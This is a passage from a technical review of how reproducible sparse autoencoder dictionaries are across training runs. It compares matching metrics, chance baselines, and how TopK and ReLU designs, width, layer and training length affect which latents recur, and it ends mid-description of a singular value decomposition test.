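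With more than two runs, one can estimate how reliably each latent recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one SAE as the anchor and compare it with N others. If Xᵢ of them contain an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the anchor's atom i, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N.

They call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment N was 95, so a stable latent recurred in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four.

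These labels are much less reliable with few runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two other seeds in its main experiments. It labels a latent stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither. A latent that recurs in half of all runs would be labelled stable in a quarter of such experiments and unstable in another quarter. With four other seeds, which the paper uses as a check, each of these error rates falls to about 6%, and with 95 both errors practically disappear.

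### What chance alone produces

Suppose two dictionaries each contain 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. The cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is close to normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the two dictionaries would have an MMCS of about 3.97 × 0.036 = 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above zero and would essentially never occur by chance.

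In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the chance baseline in the same way, from the largest of many inner products between random unit vectors. The predictions were within 0.03% of measured baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu also trained TopK SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Their MMCS levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance baseline of about 0.30.

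The older *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* describes maximum cosine scores with peaks near 0.3 and 1 in a 128-dimensional space, and speculates that the lower group might be dead neurons or noise. Random directions in 128 dimensions would give scores of about 0.3, which accounts for the lower peak.

Multiples of chance are hard to compare across models because the highest possible multiple depends on the chance level. A perfect score is 3.3 times chance where chance is 0.30, but seven times chance in the 768-dimensional example. In very small problems, chance alone can produce fairly high scores. Song and colleagues' 16-atom test used eight dimensions, where the nearest of 16 random directions to a given atom typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat, but a middling score in that test is still weak evidence of recovery.

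The simplest safeguard is to compute every score on random dictionaries too. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports its matched cosine beside that of two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between atoms was within 1.5% of the random baseline. The paper also treats scores from different pairs of runs as dependent. Five runs make ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten scores contain less information than ten independent measurements would.

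### The threshold, dead latents and duplicates

A cosine of 0.7 between two atoms is far above chance, but the atoms are not close to identical. The angle between them is about 46°, and the best multiple of one atom leaves 51% of the other's squared length unexplained. Two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can even be perpendicular to each other.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CLIP in which one atom of a ReLU SAE responded broadly to beer-related objects. Five atoms in a dictionary trained with the paper's method, ConSDL, had cosines above 0.7 with that atom, but similarities of only about 0.5 with one another. They responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Under a many-to-one rule, all five would count as the same feature as the ReLU atom.

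If the similarities have two well-separated peaks, few latents lie near the threshold, so its exact value has little effect on the percentages. Otherwise, the percentages depend on the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues varied it for several SAE designs. A stricter threshold always lowered the stable fraction and raised the unstable fraction, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same, so rankings are safer to quote than percentages. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* plots the share of matched latents over a range of thresholds instead of using a single cutoff.

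Measured agreement depends on whether dead latents are included in the denominator. If 4,096 of 16,384 latents are dead and 8,192 have a match, agreement is 50% of all latents but 67% of live ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* counts all latents except in figures marked live-only. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* keeps only latents whose encoder row and atom have a cosine above 0.1, which removes those whose weights have collapsed. Dead latents usually lower agreement because their atoms stay near their random starting directions, but they raise it if both runs share those starting directions.

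Duplicate atoms can also inflate a score, even with one-to-one matching, because extra copies in one run can pair with extra copies in the other. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests on CLIP, the full version of ConSDL scored 0.78, and a version without its penalty on similar atoms scored 0.85. But about 5,600 of the 12,288 atoms in the version without the penalty were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full version. Removing the duplicates lowered the 0.85 score.

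### Activations far from the origin

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so a large average activation can make different atoms look alike. For example, (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0.9 because they share a large third entry. Subtracting the common part (0, 0, 3) leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine is zero.

Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect on Pythia-160M. They clustered the activations with k-means and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.362, and it dropped to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation first. For the vision model DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to about zero.

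The problem is most serious for dictionaries whose atoms start at such centroids or must stay near them. Two unrelated dictionaries of this kind would look similar, and comparing them with the random-direction baseline would not reveal that the similarity comes from the shared mean, because random directions have no common mean. Ordinary SAEs should be less affected if their learned offset b is close to the mean, since their atoms then only need to represent deviations from it.

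### Same atoms, different codes

Because two SAEs with the same dictionary can give an input different codes, Nelson and colleagues measure the codes separately. They first match the atoms. For each input, S is the set of atoms active in one run and S′ the set of their active counterparts in the other, and the overlap is

IoU = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|,

the intersection over the union. If one run uses atoms 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other uses 1, 2, 5 and 6, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A second measure, the distance between the two codes relative to their typical length, also takes the coefficients into account.

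For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, agreement was 0.813 for the atoms but only 0.398 for the codes. With 40 active latents per input, that means roughly 23 were shared, whereas two random sets of 40 out of 4,096 would share less than one on average. The encoder doesn't seem to be the only cause of the disagreement, because code agreement fell to 0.350 when Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a standard sparse-coding solver and kept the learned dictionaries.

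Choi and colleagues instead calculate the correlation between matched atoms' coefficients across many inputs. (They call this MCC, but Song and colleagues use MCC for a comparison of atoms.) Their comparison on CLIP includes MP-SAE, which selects atoms one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. MP-SAE scored higher than TopK when atoms were compared (0.694 against 0.558) but lower when coefficients were compared (0.276 against 0.499), so which method looks more consistent depends on the measure. Matching latents by the images that activate them, instead of by their atoms, did not change the ranking on either measure.

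At the level of single latents, the two kinds of agreement can come apart completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

ρ = E[fᵢgⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[gⱼ²]),

where fᵢ and gⱼ are the coefficients of latents from the two runs and E is the average over inputs. They prove that atom similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the reverse, even with perfect reconstruction. For example, if both runs have two copies of an atom, one for small coefficients and one for large ones, the "small" latent in one run and the "large" latent in the other have identical atoms but are never active together. Conversely, if every input has the form (c, c), latents with the perpendicular atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) always have the same coefficient.

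Suvorikova and colleagues also compare how removing each latent's contribution changes the network's output. If the output depends linearly on the activations, this causal similarity cannot exceed ρ in magnitude. Latents with identical atoms that are active on different inputs therefore have different effects.

Their own measure also handles latents that split. Suppose two latents in one run divide the inputs of a single latent in the other run, with equal shares of its squared coefficients. Each half then has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the original, but one-to-one matching can pair the original with only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its average squared coefficient and let that weight spread over several partners, each of which must receive exactly its own weight. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from latent i to latent j, the total disagreement is

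D = Σ Pᵢⱼ · 2(1 − ρᵢⱼ).

Rarely used latents have little effect on D, but an average over atoms gives them the same weight as any other latent. D depends on the texts used for the comparison, so the paper also derives confidence intervals for it.

### Agreement as a stand-in for recovery

With synthetic data, researchers know the true dictionary and can test how well agreement between runs predicts its recovery. In Song and colleagues' 16-atom test, PW-MCC and the score comparing learned features with the true ones rose and fell together throughout training.

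When the SAE was too wide, with 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity, since several learned atoms can match a true feature about equally well and different runs learn different ones. The formula also contributes. It scores only as many pairs as the smaller dictionary has atoms, so the recovery score leaves out the 80 worst-fitting latents, while PW-MCC includes all 160.

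Choi and colleagues compared several training methods across 16 synthetic settings. Agreement between atoms correlated with recovery of the true atoms at 0.90, and agreement between codes correlated with recovery of the true codes at 0.99. These correlations are probably due in part to differences in difficulty between the settings, since an easy problem raises both scores for almost any method.

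### Stabilization

All these scores describe two finished dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish such agreement at the end of training, which they call stability, from stabilization, the convergence during training of runs that began from different points. To detect it, they calculate the distance

M = 1 − MMCS

at regular intervals. For random atoms with a width of 4,096 in 768 dimensions, M should start at about 0.87. Two ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M started high and came steadily closer, reaching about 0.17 after 50 million tokens.

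Suppose another pair of runs also ends at a distance of 0.17 but began with identical decoders. These runs moved apart during training. The endpoint score is the same for both pairs, but only in the first did the data bring different initial decoders closer together. Brzozowski and Chung raise this objection to the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which build atoms from cluster centroids, because every run started with the same decoder.

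An endpoint score also depends on when training stops. In Liu's experiment, reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, while MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Restarting dead latents raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but MMCS later fell below that of runs without restarts. It may have risen early because restarts send dead latents in both runs towards the same poorly reconstructed inputs. *Aligned Training* (2026) plots agreement throughout training for two kinds of TopK SAE, which would reveal such a temporary peak.

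Studies also differ in what they vary between random seeds. Brzozowski and Chung checked Song and colleagues' code and found that the runs used the same batches and differed only in their initial weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also kept the data order fixed. In their tests on real activations, Choi and colleagues varied both the initial weights and the data order.

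## How much independently trained dictionaries agree

Early measurements suggested that random initialization made little difference. Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier works, including Braun and colleagues' *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* (2024), as finding that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. Those were ReLU SAEs with relatively few latents. Later measurements of wider dictionaries and TopK SAEs found much less overlap, and the amount varies with the SAE's settings, the length of training and the layer.

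### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP, or feedforward block, of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens and differed only in their initial weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under the paper's rule, which uses a cosine threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%.

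An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53% instead of 42% for what appears to be the same experiment on Pythia-160M. Their paper, presented at ICLR in 2026, uses the same threshold, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A percentage from a single pair of runs is best read as a rough figure.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine runs and 36 pairs. On average, 58% of a run's latents were missing from any one other run, and about 35% were missing from all eight others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. Nine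 runs are too few to tell where it would level off.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, using 1 billion tokens of web text per SAE. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. By their definitions, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell in between. Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same configuration, so differences of a few points between its settings may not be meaningful.

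Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10% of latents were unstable, compared with 35% for Paulo and Belrose. The share was also about 10% in the SAEs most similar to Paulo and Belrose's, which have 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Two differences between the studies could each explain part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only atoms, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single MLP.

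Song and colleagues report the average similarity of matched atoms (PW-MCC) instead of a count. Their TopK SAEs averaged 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. For one pair of runs on Pythia-160M, 83% of matched atoms had a similarity above 0.58. Most atoms therefore had a recognizable partner in the other run, and a minority of poor matches lowered the average.

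### Initial weights and data order

All the runs described so far used the same data order, which probably makes them easier to match than fully independent runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested the effects of initial weights and data order separately. Li trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32 on about 200 million activations from each of two layers of Pythia-70M. Six runs had different initial weights. Two others had the same initial weights but received the data in different orders.

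At a strict cosine threshold of 0.9, overlap reached 0.198 between runs with different initial weights, compared with 0.300 for the pair that shared initial weights and differed only in data order. Sharing initial weights therefore increased overlap, but changing the data order alone still left about 70% of the dictionary without a close match. The size of the difference is uncertain because only one pair tested data order.

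Reconstruction quality did not reflect these differences. At the earlier of the two layers, the unexplained share of variance was between 0.1090 and 0.1094 in all eight runs.

### Width

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia-160M decreased as the SAE got wider. According to EleutherAI's post, at 131,072 latents, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave different partners for more than 30% of latents, even before any similarity threshold. Li's results are consistent with this, with an overlap between seeds of 0.307 at a width of 2,048.

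Gerasimov and colleagues' results follow a less regular pattern. Each cell below gives the percentage of stable latents, then the percentage of unstable ones.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 / 21.9 | 35.6 / 16.1 | 38.7 / 8.8 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7 / 8.0 | 44.0 / 6.6 | 43.2 / 5.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 / 3.1 | 47.0 / 3.5 | 43.3 / 4.0 |
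| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 / 13.6 | 55.8 / 10.9 | 63.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 / 6.2 | 56.9 / 9.6 | 31.6 / 46.8 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1 / 6.4 | 52.7 / 7.7 | 45.6 / 11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 65.3 / 4.2 | 64.7 / 2.7 | 58.8 / 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56.3 / 1.3 | 54.8 / 1.2 | 48.2 / 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 62.9 / 0.8 | 50.9 / 2.0 |

The widest SAE had a smaller stable share than the narrowest in seven of the nine layers, but a larger unstable share in only five. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and of Pythia-160M, wider SAEs had a larger stable share and a smaller unstable share.

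Part of the usual decline in agreement with width may come from undertraining, because a wider SAE has to fit more latents to the same number of tokens. Liu trained SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M with widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy. With enough training, every width ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times the agreement expected by chance, even though agreement had at first seemed to break down beyond a certain width. A perfect score in this model would be about eight times chance or more, so longer training removed the effect of width but did not make the dictionaries identical.

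Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments suggest why there may be no single best width. They found that surplus latents reduce agreement because different runs use them differently, but having too few is also a problem. With 80 latents for 800 true features, agreement was 0.60 and recovery of the true features was 0.75. When some groups of features were more common than others, the number of latents per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so a group ten times as common would get about 22 times as many latents. The same SAE can therefore have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, and widening it to help the rare features adds to the surplus for common ones.

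### Layer, base model and dataset

Dictionaries trained on later layers of GPT-2 were more reproducible. At a width of 16,384, the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. It also fell with depth in Gemma-2-2B, but not consistently in Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and less overlap in the early layers and the last layer.

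The share of unstable latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M jumps from 10% to 47% when the dictionary width doubles. Neighboring entries in the table show no similar jump. Gerasimov and colleagues note that some Pythia settings depart from the general trend, but they give no cause. A large number of dead latents, which rarely match across runs, may have caused the jump.

Agreement also depends on which part of the layer supplies the activations. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

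They also report that smaller models tend to have higher overlap, with Llama 3 8B far below the others. But the Llama SAEs were also much wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable latents in Gemma-2-2B than in the much smaller GPT-2 at comparable depths, which doesn't support a simple trend with size. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 64% of latents were stable on Pythia-70M and 67% on Pythia-160M after 1 billion tokens, and 56% on Pythia-410M and 57% on GPT-2 after 500 million tokens.

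There is much less evidence about the effect of the dataset. Paulo and Belrose saw seed dependence on two datasets, but most of the other studies trained on only one. Song and colleagues used the Pile, a large mixture of text and code, and Gerasimov and colleagues used FineWeb, a set of web pages. Some of the differences between their results could come from the text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which reported better agreement between seeds when the language model generated the training text.

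### Active latents per input

Increasing k in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, explained variance rose from 86% to 90%, but the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher k. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a lower k leaves fewer ways to combine atoms into an equally good reconstruction.

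The smallest k is not always best. In synthetic data with eight active features per input, Song and colleagues found the best recovery at k = 8. Recovery fell sharply below that value and more gradually above it. This is weak evidence about real SAEs because the data had only eight dimensions, too few for the uniqueness theorem to apply at k = 8.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests much higher values on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents, three seeds and 1 billion tokens. The paper counts a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens.

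| k | Live latents | Stable, as a share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at k = 256. There, 69% of latents never fired, but even among the latents that fired, only about 16% were stable. The cosine threshold of 0.7 wasn't the main cause either. With a threshold set from the similarities between random pairs of atoms at each k, 13% to 15% of latents had a match at k = 256, compared with 66% to 84% at the lower values of k. Near-duplicate atoms were rare at every k.

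Another possibility is that the code was no longer sparse in any useful sense. At k = 256, up to 256 of about 1,750 live latents were active at once, so the average live latent fired on roughly 15% of tokens, compared with 0.8% at k = 64. The activations had only 512 dimensions, so each reconstruction could combine half as many atoms as there were dimensions. With that many atoms, quite different dictionaries may reconstruct the data equally well.

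### Training length

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more, and agreement keeps rising long after reconstruction has stopped improving much, as in Liu's experiment on a small transformer.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* measured stability on Pythia-70M with k = 64, counting only live latents that matched either both other runs or neither. The share that matched both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Comparing runs early in training can therefore make a design look far less reproducible than it will be after more training.

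More data didn't remove all of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main GPT-2 setting. The share of unstable latents, which hardly ever recur, fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly, as extra training turned some intermediate latents into stable ones.

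Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 25 to 50 million tokens, replacing Gemma-2-2B's activations with an SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as using the reference SAE's reconstructions. However, the dictionaries still differed substantially from the reference's. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. A ReLU SAE shared 28%, 41% and 47% at the same points.

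These figures probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. The paper describes three matched pairs of latents in detail, and in two of them both latents have the same position in their dictionaries (number 2,782 in each, for example). If the runs had unrelated initial weights, the chance of this would be less than one in 10,000 per pair. The small-data SAEs and the reference therefore very likely started from the same weights.

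### TopK or ReLU?

Results conflict on which SAE design is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction on two other models.

| Study | Model and layer | Width | Measure | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Stable latents | 81% | 52% |
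| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues | CLIP | 12,288 | Mean cosine of matched atoms | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Choi and colleagues found only a slight advantage for TopK on CLIP when both designs had about 128 active latents per image. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* found an advantage for L1 training over TopK, but it tested only the strongest latents.

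Gerasimov and colleagues report the most detailed results in favor of ReLU, because they also give the explained variance. All of these SAEs have 16,384 latents and use layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
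| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

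At about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE was much more stable than the TopK SAE but explained less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain the ReLU SAE's stability, because it still had more stable latents when the two SAEs explained almost the same share of the variance, though it used 91 active latents to the TopK SAE's 32.

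An L1 penalty may help independently trained dictionaries agree because it distinguishes between solutions that reconstruct the data equally well. The TopK loss does not distinguish between them as long as each code stays within the limit on active features. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest in general terms that extra penalties and constraints reduce the number of nearly equivalent solutions.

Song and colleagues, who got the opposite result, point to dead and rarely active latents, which lower PW-MCC and were more common in their ReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs. But if the live ReLU latents agreed as well as the TopK latents did, dead latents would have to make up roughly 40% to 50% of the ReLU dictionary to explain the whole gap on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues' general training setup includes an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, which may be one reason their ReLU SAEs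 did so much better.

Tuning could also have contributed to TopK's higher score. For each design, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the best ReLU result came from the strongest L1 penalty they tested and the best TopK result from the smallest k, 20, so either design might have scored higher outside the tested range. On Gemma-2-2B, both best settings lay inside the range and TopK still scored higher, though by a smaller margin. Poorly chosen penalties therefore can't easily explain the whole result.

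Paulo and Belrose note that the very high overlap in the early ReLU studies may be partly because those SAEs had fewer latents. The number of latents can't explain the disagreement between Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 and Song and colleagues on Pythia-160M, because both used 16,384. Those two studies did differ in the language model, the text and the number of tokens (1 billion for GPT-2 and 500 million for Pythia-160M).

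In Song and colleagues' experiments, JumpReLU ranked sixth of seven designs on Pythia-160M, with a PW-MCC of 0.49, but second on Gemma-2-2B, with 0.74. A ranking from one model and training setup is therefore a poor guide to the ranking in another. The evidence for ReLU is strongest on GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues matched the width and reported the reconstruction quality. Comparing only live latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B would show how much of TopK's advantage remains.

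### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Some published SAEs may not have been initialized independently. Paulo and Belrose reported that all of Gemma Scope started from one seed. If so, matches between its layers are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

Two SAEs with the same shape and seed can begin with identical weights, even if they will train on different layers. Latent 500 at layer 10 then starts in the same direction as latent 500 at layer 11. Activations in neighboring layers of the residual stream are similar because each layer only adds to what is already there. The two latents may therefore develop similarly and end up matching, whereas with different starts they would have learned different atoms.

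Researchers could test for this by checking how often matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. If the two SAEs were initialized independently, only about one of the 16,384 latents should have its match at the same position. A stronger test would retrain one of the SAEs from a new seed and count how many matches remain.

A shared seed is unlikely to account for all cross-layer agreement. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. If matches came mainly from the shared seed, unstable latents should have them at least as often, because they depend most on the initial weights. Cross-layer matching in Gemma Scope may therefore be fairly reliable for latents that would recur under any seed, but one can't tell from the collection which latents those are.

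## What the features that fail to recur are

A latent with no counterpart in other runs has at least three possible explanations. It could be noise left over from training. It could be one of several equally good directions for describing the same part of the activations, and the other runs learned different ones. Or it could represent something real that the other runs did not learn.

If a latent that fails to recur is noise, it should have no clear meaning and little effect on the network. If it is an alternative direction, it should lie in a space that other runs also cover. If it is a feature that another run missed, adding it to that run's dictionary should improve reconstruction. Each explanation may be right for some latents.

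### Clear explanations for unshared latents

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the latents in two of their Pythia-160M runs were interpretable by generating automated explanations for them. A language model described what each latent responds to, and a score measured how well that description predicted which texts the latent fires on. They used 100 texts on which the latent fired and 100 on which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

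Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one run also scored well. The first three rows below show unshared latents with good explanations, and the last shows a shared latent for comparison.

| Cosine similarity | Latent in the first run (score) | Its match in the second run (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters inside a longer word (0.56) |
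| 0.27 | Definite articles and other common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

Paulo and Belrose chose the first three pairs for the contrast between their scores. Most poorly matched latents had low or average scores, so these are unusually clear cases. All three concern legal text, which the second run also had to reconstruct, probably with other latents.

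The latents that fail to recur respond to consistent patterns in the text, so they are not noise in the simplest sense. But a good explanation of a latent doesn't prove that it reflects something the network learned, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also have latents with good explanations.

### What stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stable and unstable latents in their main GPT-2 experiment. The last three rows below give the share of explanations scoring above 0.7 that contain a given word.

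| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a latent fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| "Substring" in the explanation | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| "Starting" in the explanation | 5.2% | 27.6% |
| "Phrase" in the explanation | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling. One fires on "Tor" at the start of words, and another on words ending in "-el". Stable latents more often respond to how words function, firing on reflexive pronouns, for example, or the phrase "so as to". The difference is clear enough that OpenAI's GPT-5 could sort 100 explanations into the two groups with 88% accuracy, with no other information about the latents.

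Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the latents matter by removing random sets of them from the SAE's output. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. At the average rates above, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Even so, removing unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, while removing stable ones reduced it substantially. When the reduced reconstruction replaced the network's real activations, its next-word predictions also worsened much more if the stable latents were the ones removed.

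A latent with a small average effect isn't necessarily noise. A latent for words that start with "Tor" can be accurate and still have little effect on average, because few words start that way.

### An exception among the most important latents

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite pattern among the most important latents. They measured the importance of each latent in TopK SAEs by how much the network's prediction loss rose when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

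They traced this to a single dominant direction. A few activations in these networks are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction. Suppose this direction is (1, 0, 0) and the input is (12, 0, 0). At least three codes reconstruct it perfectly:

- 12 × (1, 0, 0)
- 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0)
- 10 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, 0, −0.8)

The TopK loss is the same for all three. If one run uses the pair with ±0.8 in the second coordinate and another run uses the pair with ±0.8 in the third, the cosine similarity between their atoms is only 0.36. Removing one atom from a pair also badly damages the reconstruction, because nothing cancels the sideways part of the other atom. The reconstruction becomes (6, −8, 0), for example, instead of (12, 0, 0).

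An L1 penalty does favor the single atom, because the coefficients add up to 12 for the single atom and 20 for each pair. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction, so the penalty did more than replace pairs with single atoms.

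The latents that jointly rebuild the dominant direction make up about 1% of live latents, so random samples like those in the masking test would contain few of them. These latents also explain little of the disagreement across the whole dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, at least 73% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models, but the recurrence rate across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

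### Different atoms that span the same space

A similar freedom of choice can arise wherever the data fill a plane or a larger space. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a plane, and so do the same axes rotated by 37°, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The input (2, 4) has the code (2, 4) in the original axes and (4, 2) in the rotated ones:

4(0.8, 0.6) + 2(−0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4).

The two codes are equally sparse. Sparsity favors one pair of axes only if many inputs lie along particular directions, because a single atom in such a direction can then represent each input along it.

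In this example, each rotated atom has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one of the originals, which would count as a match. With more dimensions, the matches can disappear altogether. Compare the four standard axes in four dimensions with these atoms:

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no atom recurs at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

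Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable atoms in GPT-2 behave in this way:

1. Collect the unstable atoms of one run as the columns of a matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that capture the most of the atoms' total squared length, strongest first.
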